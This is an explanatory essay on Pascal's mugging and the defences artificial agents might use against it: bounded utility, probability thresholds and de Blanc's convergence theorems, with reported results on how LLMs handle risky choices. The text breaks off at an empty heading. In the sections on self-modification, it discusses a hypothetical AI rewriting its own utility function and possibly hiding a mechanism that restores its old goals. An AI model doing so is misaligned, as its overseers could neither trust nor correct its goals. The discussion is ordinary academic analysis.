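# Imprecise credences, bounded utility, probability thresholds and leverage penalties as defences against Pascal's mugging in artificial agents

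## What is a Pascal's mugging, and why would an artificial agent pay?

A Pascal's mugging is an offer or threat whose stakes are so large that they outweigh its tiny probability in an expected-utility calculation. In the usual story, a stranger promises someone an enormous reward in exchange for a little money. The promise is almost certainly a lie, but the reward is so big that the victim should pay under the standard rule of decision theory, which is to maximise expected utility. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument that one should wager on God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. A mugging has the same structure but finite stakes, so the victim cannot reject it on the grounds that infinite values break the arithmetic.

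Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post about how to program an AI, gave the problem its name. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue, introduced the problem to philosophy journals.

### Expected utility

The standard rule tells an agent to maximise expected utility. It needs two kinds of number. A probability, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the agent believes that something is or will be the case. A utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, on a scale where the size of the gaps matters: a gain of 10 is worth twice a gain of 5. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

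EU(act) = Σ p(outcome, given the act) × u(outcome)

In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson consider a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. For someone who values every dollar equally, accepting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so an agent that maximises expected utility accepts.

The main case for the rule is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. An agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. The axioms are:

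- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever the rest of the gamble holds, so long as the rest is the same in both.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C beats B when A is likely enough, and loses to B when C is likely enough.

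Many philosophers defend the axioms with money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, after which it has paid for something it could have kept for free. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, lists money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, accepts only three. An agent that violates continuity will pay a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. This is the nearest thing to a money pump against such an agent, and it looks foolish, but it is not a guaranteed loss.

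### Bostrom's dialogue and Yudkowsky's AI

In Bostrom's story, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, the mugger will bring back ten times that amount tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of that at about 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, which would be worth accepting at the same odds. Pascal reasonably replies that he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much harder to believe than one of 100, because he doubts that the man has so much money.

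The mugger gets round this by claiming magical powers and offering days of happy life instead of money. Pascal values each extra day equally, however many he already has. The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. He has now given a single probability for every promise before hearing how large the promise will be, so the mugger can choose one large enough to outweigh the low probability. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would break even. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected net gain of 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

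In Yudkowsky's version, the stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. The number in the threat has one more arrow and is vastly larger still.

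Yudkowsky chose this notation because of how an idealised AI might form its beliefs. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical scheme that gives each hypothesis a starting probability, which halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that generates the hypothesis. A very short program can produce 3↑↑↑↑3. An extra arrow in the threat adds only a few bits to the program, so the probability falls by a modest factor while the number of victims, and with it the utility at stake, grows by a far larger one. According to LessWrong's *Pascal's Mugging*, Peter de Blanc proved in the same year that the expected utility of an act is undefined for an agent with unbounded utilities and beliefs of this general kind.

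A person who hears the threat dismisses it. Yudkowsky's point was that an AI has no separate judgment with which to overrule its instructions, because "an AI is its code." He considered several fixes, including a penalty for hypotheses that require a lot of computation, but none satisfied him.

### Promises and threats

Bostrom's mugger promises a good, while Yudkowsky's threatens a harm. The expected-utility calculation is the same except for the sign, but a defence can work against one and fail against the other. For instance, a utility function bounded above but not below limits how good a promised outcome can be, but not how bad a threatened one can be. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. Someone who claims to control an infinitely large universe threatens to eradicate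 paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI gives him a few resources. A probability of 10^-12 is enough to make it give in. The paper suggests that such an AI might want to rewrite its own utility function to become immune.

There is also a defence that works against threats but not promises. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post, argues that the threat stops being a problem if the agent commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. Anyone who knows about the commitment has little reason to make the threat. But Bostrom's mugger offers the kind of trade that the commitment allows, so the numerical example below uses a promise.

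The problem can arise without anyone promising a reward. Hájek and Jackson observe that a random person in a stadium might, with some tiny probability, have the mugger's powers too, and the expected-value calculation would then favour walking up to strangers and giving them one's wallet. The same reasoning suggests a way out, since some strangers might punish people who pay or reward people who refuse. Hiller and Hansen, whom Hájek and Jackson cite, propose that every possible mugger has a counterpart who would give a similar reward for refusing the first, so that the two cancel. Whether they cancel closely enough depends on the probabilities and the sizes of the rewards.

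### The example offer

Suppose a mugger asks an agent for 5 units of utility and promises 10^15 units in return. The agent believes the promise with probability 10^-12, one in a trillion, and its utility function has no upper bound. The expected gain is 10^-12 × 10^15 = 1,000 units, or 995 after subtracting the 5 units it gives up, so the agent pays. It would pay for any promise above 5 × 10^12 units at the same probability, and this promise is 200 times that threshold.

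A more sceptical agent is no safer. At a probability of 10^-15 it refuses the first offer, and the mugger adds three zeros:

| Promised gain | Probability | Expected gain | Expected gain less cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^-12 | 1,000 | 995 | pays |
| 10^15 | 10^-15 | 1 | −4 | refuses |
| 10^18 | 10^-15 | 1,000 | 995 | pays |

If the agent also thinks that refusing might bring it 10^15 units, its choice depends on the difference between the two probabilities. It pays if the probability of getting the prize by paying exceeds the probability of getting it by refusing by more than 5 × 10^-15, which is half a per cent of the original 10^-12. For the two possibilities to cancel, their probabilities must therefore match to within half a per cent, and a promise a thousand times larger makes that margin a thousand times smaller. One reader of Yudkowsky's post remarked that people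 keep their word more often than chance would predict. If hearing the promise shifts the agent's beliefs towards paying by more than the margin, the cancellation fails.

Kosonen argues that whether maximising expected utility wins in the long run depends on which gambles come up. The long-run defence of paying relies on the average result over many gambles tending towards the expected one. But an agent that accepts a million independent offers like this one spends 5 million units, and the chance that even one mugger delivers is about one in a million. Over that run, refusing is overwhelmingly likely to be the better policy.

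Bales also doubts that an AI would pay £100 to an adversary who promises it infinite value in return. The AI would have to ask whether paying a probable liar is the best way to pursue infinite value, and plausibly it is not. The AI may well refuse that particular adversary, but it would then spend the £100 on some other remote chance of vast value, so tiny probabilities would still determine its decisions.

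What would it take to refuse, whatever the mugger says? Write G for the size of the promise and c for the cost. Let p(G) be the probability that paying brings G, less the probability that refusing would. Let u(G) be the utility of G, and let w be the weight that the agent's decision rule gives to a probability. The agent turns down every such offer only if

w(p(G)) × u(G) < c, for every G.

An expected-utility maximiser weights each outcome by its probability, so w(p) = p. If its utility is proportional to the promised payoff G, and its probability that the mugger will deliver never falls below some fixed positive number, then probability times utility exceeds c once G is large enough. Even at a probability of 10^-100, the agent will hand over the 5 units if the mugger promises more than 5 × 10^100.

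Each of the four defences changes a different part of this expression. A bounded utility function keeps u(G) between a fixed floor and ceiling. Probability discounting changes w by treating every probability below a fixed threshold as zero. A leverage penalty lowers p(G) at least in proportion to the size of the effect that someone claims the agent can have. Imprecise credences replace the agent's single probability function with a set of them, called a credal set, so the agent has many products instead of one and needs a further rule for choosing.

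An agent can meet the condition and still choose badly. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, compares the magical stranger with a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children. The warlord promises to release it, in exchange for some pocket change, if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the stranger but take the warlord's bet, even if both had the same expected value. People who share that judgement want a defence that stops muggings but still allows ordinary long shots, which is harder than refusing everything improbable.

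### Which artificial agents this concerns

The argument applies directly to an explicit planner, a system that stores probabilities and utilities, multiplies them, and picks the act with the highest total. The purest example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that weighs hypotheses about its surroundings much as Solomonoff induction does. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions. Other systems are vulnerable to a mugging only to the extent that they behave like such a planner. Bales doubts that even very advanced AI will behave exactly like one, because the full calculation is intractable and because immunity to money pumps may not be worth what it takes to achieve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that many deployed systems are too approximate for expected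 utility theory to describe them fully.

Large language models have no explicit utility function, but researchers have tested how closely they resemble maximisers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of preferences were circular, so their preferences were nearly transitive. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that when models reason before answering, they comply better with the four axioms and by default maximise expected gains. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took 99% of the gambles with a higher expected value than a sure alternative and 3% of those with a lower one. The older GPT-4o-mini discriminated much less, taking 83% and 54%.

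Of these experiments, the closest to a mugging uses the St. Petersburg game. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every extra toss. The expected prize is infinite, yet people will pay only a small sum to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on the game, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*. At the more random of two sampling settings, 26 of the 28 named a finite price, with a median of $10, which resembles human caution. When they stopped the game after 20 tosses, which makes its expected value $21, 26 of the 28 models followed the expected value. A low bid in the open-ended game is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse a mugger who states his numbers, like the one in the example offer.

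The effect is also easy to disrupt. Tak and colleagues found that prompting a model to feel mildly afraid stopped it gambling altogether. The risk of mugging therefore varies with the prompt and training in language models, whereas in explicit planners it follows from the design.

### Four ways to compare the defences

A defence should at least make the agent refuse the example offer. The defences also differ in their other effects on the agent, and four properties matter here.

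An agent is exploitable, in the strict sense, if it is vulnerable to money pumps, which guarantee it a loss. Paying a Pascal's mugger does not count, because the agent keeps a tiny chance of the prize. An expected-utility maximiser can therefore be immune to every money pump and still pay anyone who promises a large enough prize. Some of the changes that stop it from paying make it vulnerable to money pumps. Bales cautions that real adversaries mostly use false information, economic power or force, and that satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory protects an agent against none of these.

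An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, it still wants to carry out the plan it judged best at the start. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), an expected-utility maximiser plans by valuing each branch of a decision tree on the assumption that its later choices will maximise the same utility. An agent with a different rule may not be able to count on its later self to follow the plan. Russell (2022) takes up this theme in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a continuation of Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and they discuss how far that would help him plan to avoid the next mugger.

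Computability covers two questions: whether any program could work out what the rule recommends, and whether it could do so in a reasonable time. Ordinary expected utility is already hard to compute. Bales notes that the calculation is intractable when the agent distinguishes very many states of the world, and that grouping those states coarsely makes it manageable but loses detail.

Predictability is how well designers can tell in advance what the agent will do. Bales argues that they can predict nothing from knowing only that it maximises expected utility, because any behaviour fits some choice of probabilities and utilities. Designers who know the agent's probabilities and utilities can do better, but they may need to know them very precisely. In the example offer, the agent pays if it gives the stranger's claim to magical powers a probability of 10^-12 and refuses at 10^-15, and few people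 could say which probability the claim deserves.

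## Does a bounded utility function make an agent refuse?

A bounded utility function limits how much a mugger's offer can be worth to an agent. If no outcome is worth more than B, an agent that assigns probability p to the mugger keeping a promise can expect at most p × B from it, however much the mugger promises. This prevents exploitation only if the bound is low enough, although *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post, concludes that muggers cannot exploit an agent with a bounded utility function.

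### How low must the ceiling be?

The example offer was stated in units of utility. To bound utility, it has to be separated from the goods that produce it. So let the 5 units and the 10^15 units now be amounts of something the agent wants, such as happy days, and let u(x) be the utility of having x of them. One simple bounded function is

u(x) = Bx / (B + |x|)

For amounts much smaller than B, u(x) is almost equal to x, so the agent treats everyday gains much as an agent with unbounded utility would. At x = B the utility is half of B, and it approaches B as x grows further, without ever reaching it. Losses are treated symmetrically, so utility always stays above −B.

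If B is 10^6, the utility of 10^15 days is just under a million, and a 10^-12 chance of it is worth about 10^-6. Giving up 5 days reduces utility by about 5, so the agent refuses. It would still refuse if the mugger promised 3↑↑↑↑3 days. If B is 10^13, the utility of 10^15 days is 9.9 × 10^12 and the same chance of it is worth 9.9, so the agent gives up the 5 days.

To refuse every promise, the agent needs p × B to be less than the cost c, so B must be below c/p, which is 5 × 10^12 in the example. The designer therefore has to guess the highest probability a mugger could induce. If a clever demonstration could raise the agent's probability to one in a million, B would have to be below 5 million.

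Kosonen points out that a bounded agent never escapes the mugging entirely, because a tiny chance of reaching the ceiling is still worth something. With B at 10^6, the agent in the example would give up about a millionth of a day. To extract 5 days at that rate, the mugger would have to come back 5 million times, and the agent would have to give the mugger's claim the same odds each time. Kosonen also considers whether the universe might have room for only a limited number of people, which would bound total well-being without any change to the agent. That ceiling would probably be far too high to make the agent refuse.

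A low ceiling can be a problem because the agent also needs to take ordinary long shots, like Kaczmarek's bet with the warlord. The bounded function does fairly well on these. A 10^-5 chance of 10^8 days has the same expected number of days as the mugger's offer, 1,000. With B at 10^6, the expected utility of this chance is 9.9, so the agent gives up 5 days for it while still refusing the mugger. But the agent won't give up 5 days for anything with a probability below 5 in a million, however good the outcome and however solid the evidence for the odds.

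### What the agent already has

These calculations all start from zero, but an agent that cares about everyone's welfare might start from a very large total. Suppose it counts 10^13 happy days as already secured, which is less than three and a half years for each of 8 billion people. With B at 10^6, its utility is within 0.1 of the ceiling, so the mugger can offer it almost no further gain, but it still pays.

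The reason is that the 5 days have lost even more of their value than the prize has. Giving them up costs the agent only 5 × 10^-14, and the 10^-12 chance of another 10^15 days is worth 9.9 × 10^-14, nearly twice as much. If w is what the agent already has, the room left below the ceiling is B²/(B + w), while the cost of giving up c is roughly cB²/(B + w)², which shrinks faster. The agent can resist every promise only if

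p × (B + w) ≤ c

Each day it already has therefore weakens its resistance exactly as much as raising the ceiling by one would.

Other bounded functions behave differently. Take

u(x) = B(1 − e^(−x/B))

This function also has a ceiling at B, but adding w to every outcome multiplies every difference in utility by the same factor, e^(−w/B). The cost and the prize, measured in utility, shrink by the same proportion, so the agent's choice doesn't depend on how much it starts with.

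| Utility function | B | Already has | Expected gain | Cost of 5 days | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bx/(B + \|x\|) | 10^6 | 0 | 10^-6 | 5 | refuses |
| Bx/(B + \|x\|) | 10^13 | 0 | 9.9 | 5 | pays |
| Bx/(B + \|x\|) | 10^6 | 10^13 | 9.9 × 10^-14 | 5 × 10^-14 | pays |
| B(1 − e^(−x/B)) | 10^6 | 0 | 10^-6 | 5 | refuses |
| B(1 − e^(−x/B)) | 10^6 | 10^13 | 10^-6 × e^(−10^7) | 5 × e^(−10^7) | refuses |

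### Threats need a floor

The exponential function's ceiling protects the agent from promises, but its lack of a floor is a serious weakness, because utility falls faster and faster as losses mount. If B is 10^6 and the agent assigns a mugger's threat a probability of 10^-12, the mugger can extract 5 days by threatening to destroy about 15.4 million days. An agent with linear utility would give in only if the threat exceeded 5 × 10^12 days, which is over 300,000 times larger.

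The function Bx/(B + |x|) does have a floor. Starting from zero with B at 10^6, the agent would give up no more than about a millionth of a day to avoid a 10^-12 chance of a loss of any size. But the agent is very easy to mug when things are already going very badly. At −10^13 days it is close to the floor, and losing 5 more days lowers its utility by only 5 × 10^-14. Gaining 10^15 days would take it almost to the ceiling, so a 10^-12 chance of that gain raises its expected utility by about 2 × 10^-6, which is 40 million times the utility it loses by giving up the 5 days.

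No utility function avoids both problems. Only linear and exponential functions make an agent's choices independent of what it already has, and each is unbounded in at least one direction. So an agent whose utility is bounded above and below will be easier to mug in some circumstances than in others.

### De Blanc's theorems

In the cases so far, the unbounded agent has had an expected utility to calculate, but it may have none if it gives every computable world a positive probability. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) models the world as an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tried a finite set of inputs and seen the outputs. It gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits those results, and a program could calculate a positive lower bound for each probability. Utility depends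 on the output, and the agent has to calculate the expected utility of an input it has not yet tried.

The expected utility is a sum over all the hypotheses, each contributing its probability times the utility of the output it predicts. The proof shows that this sum never settles:

1. Put all programs in a numbered list. For each program that outputs a number on the untried input, build a hypothesis that reproduces the data so far and then predicts an output whose utility is at least as large as that number. (If utility is unbounded only below, the predicted output is correspondingly bad.)
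2. This construction is mechanical, so a program can calculate a limit on how improbable each of these hypotheses is.
3. Look at the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. As n grows, this record repeatedly overtakes any function that a program can calculate. It is a relative of the busy beaver numbers, which measure how much a program of a given length can produce before it stops.
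4. The record therefore overtakes the limit in step 2 infinitely often. Each time, utility exceeds one divided by the probability, and their product is at least 1 in size.

A sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge, so a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

Yudkowsky's case of 3↑↑↑↑3 victims is an example of this. The draft note *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* gives a simpler argument of the same kind. A program can contain everything the agent has observed, along with some number m. Writing m takes about log m bits, so the program's prior probability is roughly a constant divided by m. If the value of the world it describes, f(m), grows fast enough for the sum of f(m)/m to diverge, expected utility diverges too.

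de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents like AIXI, which act repeatedly and compare whole policies. If utility is unbounded above, in a way that a program can verify, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it is unbounded below, the value is either minus infinity or undefined, and if it is unbounded in both directions, it is always undefined. Experience does not help the agent, because the hypotheses that cause the trouble predicted all its observations with certainty. By Bayes' rule, the evidence can never make them less likely.

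An agent in this position has no need of a mugger. Paying and refusing both have undefined or infinite expected utility, and so does everything else it could do. De Blanc lists several ways out:

- Utility could depend on the world itself instead of the agent's perceptions, in which case the theorem would not apply, though a similar one might.
- Utility could be uncomputable. If the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that generates it, utility is unbounded but its expectation is finite.
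- The agent could consider fewer worlds.
- Utility could be bounded, which de Blanc thinks may be simplest.

Any finite bound makes the sums converge, including B = 10^13, at which the agent in the example pays. The theorems are therefore a good reason to have a bound, but they don't determine how low it should be.

### Do rational preferences have to be bounded?

De Blanc's results depend on a particular kind of prior. Other arguments for boundedness start from the preferences themselves.

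Kosonen shows that the standard axioms already imply that utility is bounded if gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. Suppose there is an endless series of prizes, each at least twice as good as the last. A gamble that gives the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and so on has infinite expected utility, and so does any chance of playing it, however small. The continuity axiom requires a modest certain prize to be better than a small enough chance of the gamble, but here no chance is small enough. Violating continuity may not be a serious failing, given Bales's doubts about the money pump for continuity.

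The argument in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano, 2022) does not assume continuity, a utility function or even transitive preferences. It needs only a baseline and an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last relative to that baseline. Suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of the baseline, a 1/4 chance of the first prize, a 1/8 chance of the second and so on. Replacing each outcome with a coin flip between the baseline and the next prize up is an improvement every time, so the new lottery should be better. But the new lottery gives each outcome the same probability as the old one, so the lottery would have to be better than itself.

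If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker principle is enough for a contradiction. The principle is that if every lottery in a mixture is worse than some baseline outcome, the mixture is also worse than the baseline, and likewise for better. Christiano constructs a lottery whose prizes alternate between good and bad, starting with a good one, each more than twice as important as the last. If the prizes are paired from the first onward, every pair is worse than the baseline. If the first prize is set aside and the rest are paired, the first prize and every pair are better than the baseline. The principle therefore implies that the same lottery is both worse and better than the baseline.

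Several readers of the post objected that both arguments mix infinitely many lotteries. An agent that considered only finite mixtures could keep its unbounded utilities. Christiano replies that a realistic agent with unbounded utilities should give some probability to facing a lottery like the St. Petersburg game. This reply is convincing for agents like AIXI, because a prior over all computable worlds includes such lotteries whether or not the designer wants them. It is less convincing for an agent with a short, fixed list of possible outcomes, but that agent's utilities are bounded anyway.

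*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes Lin, who values money linearly and holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. She would gladly swap it for a ticket to another such game plus $100. But if she first found out what the other ticket had won, she would refuse to swap, whatever the sum, because her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than any finite amount. Lin violates the principle that if one option is at least as good as another whatever the answer to some question, it is at least as good overall. The question here has infinitely many possible answers, but Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting the principle when there are finitely many apply just as well.

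The principle rules out an endless series of prizes that at least double in value each time. Any agent with a bounded utility function satisfies it, but Russell and Isaacs show that an agent can also satisfy it without one. Their example is Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay home. For her the aquarium is infinitely better than the park, so she always takes the option with the higher chance of the aquarium and considers the park only to break ties. No real-valued utility function can represent her preferences, but she satisfies the principle because three outcomes cannot form an endless series of ever better prizes. She would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for a 10^-12 chance of the aquarium. An agent can therefore pass this test of rationality and still be easier to mug than the agent in the example offer.

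### Does a bound misstate the agent's goals?

The most common objection to bounds is that they change what the agent wants in order to fix how it chooses. One commenter quoted under Christiano's post wrote, "The utility function is not up for grabs." This commenter values additional life without any upper limit and does not see why a puzzle about infinite gambles should change that. Christiano partly concedes the point. He calls rejecting unbounded utilities by far the easiest way out, but doubts that people are free to reject a statement about their own preferences. Another reader is less sympathetic to the objection, and thinks people can claim to have unbounded utility even if the claim has no connection to how they make decisions.

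Russell and Isaacs also give little weight to the intuition that paying a mugger is absurd. They cite an experiment in which people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as others did to save 20,000. If human judgement is that insensitive to scale, our reluctance to pay for a tiny chance of something enormous may also be a mistake. This is a fair reason to doubt that refusing is always correct. A designer might still want an AI that refuses, because one that pays would hand its resources to anyone who claimed the stakes were high enough.

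The objection is more serious when the bound affects decisions that involve no mugger. Kosonen discusses a case from Beckstead and Thomas in which an agent chooses between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives many happy lives on heads and one headache on tails. The second gives vastly more happy lives on heads and two headaches on tails. With the function Bx/(B + |x|) and B at 10^6, raising the number of happy days from 10^13 to 10^15 adds only 0.099 to utility. If a headache is as bad as a happy day is good, the agent gives up an even chance of a hundred times as much happiness to avoid an equal chance of one more headache. The lower bound has a matching effect on suffering, where an even chance of one extra lollipop can outweigh an equal chance of a vast number of additional unhappy lives. The agent is also timid near its upper bound, where it would take a guaranteed 10^10 happy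 days over a 99.9% chance of any larger number.

In another case Kosonen discusses, the past changes what the agent should do now. Suppose humanity's past was probably great, but may have been mediocre. One option creates very many happy lives if the past was great, and the other creates a few if it was mediocre. If a great past has already brought utility close to its upper bound, the agent may choose the small chance of a few happy lives over the large chance of very many, which few people who want to promote happiness would want.

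### Better for no one and worse for some

Kosonen's main result applies to agents that aim to increase total well-being. If the number of people has no limit, neither does the total, so the agent has to pass it through a bounded function before calculating expectations. Kosonen proves that such an agent will sometimes choose an option that is better for no one and worse for someone. This violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better overall if, given the risks, it is at least as good for everyone and better for some.

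The simplest case involves one person, Alice. Suppose that total well-being, x, is 10^6 happy days and that the agent's utility function is Bx/(B + |x|), with B also equal to 10^6. Alice can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 10,020 days or losing 10,000. If more expected days are better for her, the gamble is good for her, and it affects nobody else. But the gain would raise the agent's utility by about 2,493 and the loss would lower it by about 2,513, so the agent turns down the gamble on her behalf.

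Kosonen describes a case in which the agent rejects a gamble that is good for Alice, even if Alice is cautious too and her own good flattens out in the same way as the agent's utility. Many other people will have wonderful lives if the coin lands heads and neutral lives if it lands tails. Alice's gamble benefits her on heads and harms her on tails, and it has no effect on the others. With enough other people, the total on heads is already near the ceiling, so the agent gives her possible gain almost no weight but counts her possible loss in full.

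The general proof uses a gamble with an even chance of raising or lowering Alice's well-being by the same amount. If the agent found the gamble at least as good as no gamble at every level of everyone else's total well-being, each equal increase in the total would have to add at least as much utility as the one before, and utility would grow without limit. If instead the agent found avoiding the gamble at least as good at every total, utility would fall without limit as the total fell. An agent whose utility is bounded above and below must therefore favour the gamble at some totals and oppose it at others. Whatever Alice's own attitude to risk, the agent's choice goes against her interests at some total.

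This is a strong objection to bounding the utility function of an AI that is supposed to act for the good of everyone, although Kosonen notes that probability discounting also violates ex ante Pareto. An agent that maximised average well-being could avoid the problem if each individual's utility were bounded, but it might then prefer adding miserable people to adding happy ones. The objection does not apply to an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, because it is not trying to combine anyone's interests.

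### Would an unbounded agent bound itself?

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* suggests that a paperclip maximiser might change its utility function to make itself immune to muggings. According to the paper, such a change makes sense only if the AI expects it to produce a better result by its current utility function. The AI must also care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to see, at least in part, that its utility function has changed. An AI that expected to become the most powerful agent would have little reason to make the change.

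Such a change, like a commitment to ignore blackmail, makes sense against threats but not promises. An unbounded AI expects to gain 995 units from the example offer, so by its current utility function, becoming an agent that refuses would give up that expected gain.

The change might not work even against threats, because other agents would have reason to suspect a hidden mechanism that later restores the old goals. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* also points out that refusing to give in does not deter someone who wants to carry out the mugging for its own sake. The AI could leave its utility unbounded and add a heavy penalty for giving in to blackmail, but *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* notes that blackmail is hard to define. For example, a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95 is also making a demand. The AI might also still want to be able to bribe some of its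 enemies.

An AI with a computable, unbounded utility function and a prior over all computable worlds would also have difficulty deciding whether to bound that function. It would have to compare the expected utility of bounding it with that of leaving it unbounded, and by de Blanc's theorems neither is a finite number.

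## What happens if an agent ignores probabilities below a threshold?

Probability discounting sets probabilities below a threshold to zero and, unlike a bound on utility, leaves the agent's goals unchanged. If the threshold is 10^-9, the agent in the example offer ignores the 10^-12 chance that the mugger will keep his promise. This leaves a sure loss of 5 units, so the agent refuses. It would also refuse a promise of 3↑↑↑↑3 units at the same probability, even if its utility function were unbounded.

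### Thresholds from Bernoulli to Monton

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St. Petersburg game, proposed in 1714 to solve it by ignoring small probabilities, according to the forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism*. He wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expected prize. Kosonen describes how two later French thinkers chose specific thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37, because he thought nobody would worry about it.

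Both thresholds look too high today. Lewis (2022), in *Most\*, small probabilities aren't pascalian*, lists routine precautions against risks of about one in a million, in fields such as aviation safety and asteroid defence. An agent with Buffon's threshold would take none of them. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt is sensible but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff.

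The philosopher N. J. J. Smith, one of the idea's two prominent modern defenders, argued in 2014 that ignoring very small probabilities is permissible but not compulsory, because any practical norm allows some tolerance for error. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, a post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, illustrates this with a building plan that calls for a board 10.5 cm wide but accepts one 2 mm out. The post objects that a builder can explain why 2 mm makes no difference, perhaps because the fittings still work, but Smith gives no comparable reason for ignoring a small probability.

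Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, goes further than Smith and argues that people should ignore very small probabilities, because otherwise they will very probably end up "poor and on death's door". People live only once, so they have no long run in which a rare win could make up for their losses. Monton would pay $50 for the St. Petersburg game, which implies a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row. Other people may reasonably choose different thresholds.

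With Monton's threshold, the agent in the example offer pays, because the probability of 10^-12 is about 2,000 times the threshold. Bostrom's Pascal, who gave the mugger's promise a probability of 10^-16, would keep his wallet.

### The cliff

A threshold creates a sudden jump in how much a promise is worth. For an agent with a threshold of 10^-9, a promise of 10^15 units changes in value as follows:

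| Probability | Value without a threshold | Value with a threshold | Choice with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-12 | 1,000 | 0 | refuses |
| 0.999 × 10^-9 | 999,000 | 0 | refuses |
| 10^-9 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | pays |

The agent won't give up 5 units for the prize when its probability is just below the threshold, but would give up almost a million when the probability is at the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call this threshold timidity in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Such an agent would rather create one life with a probability just above the threshold than 10^80 lives with a probability just below it, however close the two probabilities are.

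Above the threshold, the agent has no protection. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a devil who approaches someone holding a ticket for one more year of happy life. He offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is below 10^-21.

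An agent that values years equally and has a threshold of 10^-9 would accept 20,712 of these swaps and refuse the next one. By then it would have exchanged a guaranteed year for about a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^20,712 years. An agent with the bounded function Bx/(B + |x|) and B = 10^6 years would stop after nine swaps, with a 99.1% chance of a billion years. The threshold only limits how small a probability the agent will act on, and Beckstead and Thomas see no way to set it that rules out all the objectionable long shots and no others.

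One way to make the cutoff less abrupt is to make the threshold vague. Another, which Monton discusses, is to reduce probabilities just above the threshold without taking them to zero. Kosonen replies that a larger prize can make up for the reduction. If the agent treats a probability of 10^-9 as 10^-10, for example, the mugger only has to promise ten times as much.

### How finely should the agent divide the possibilities?

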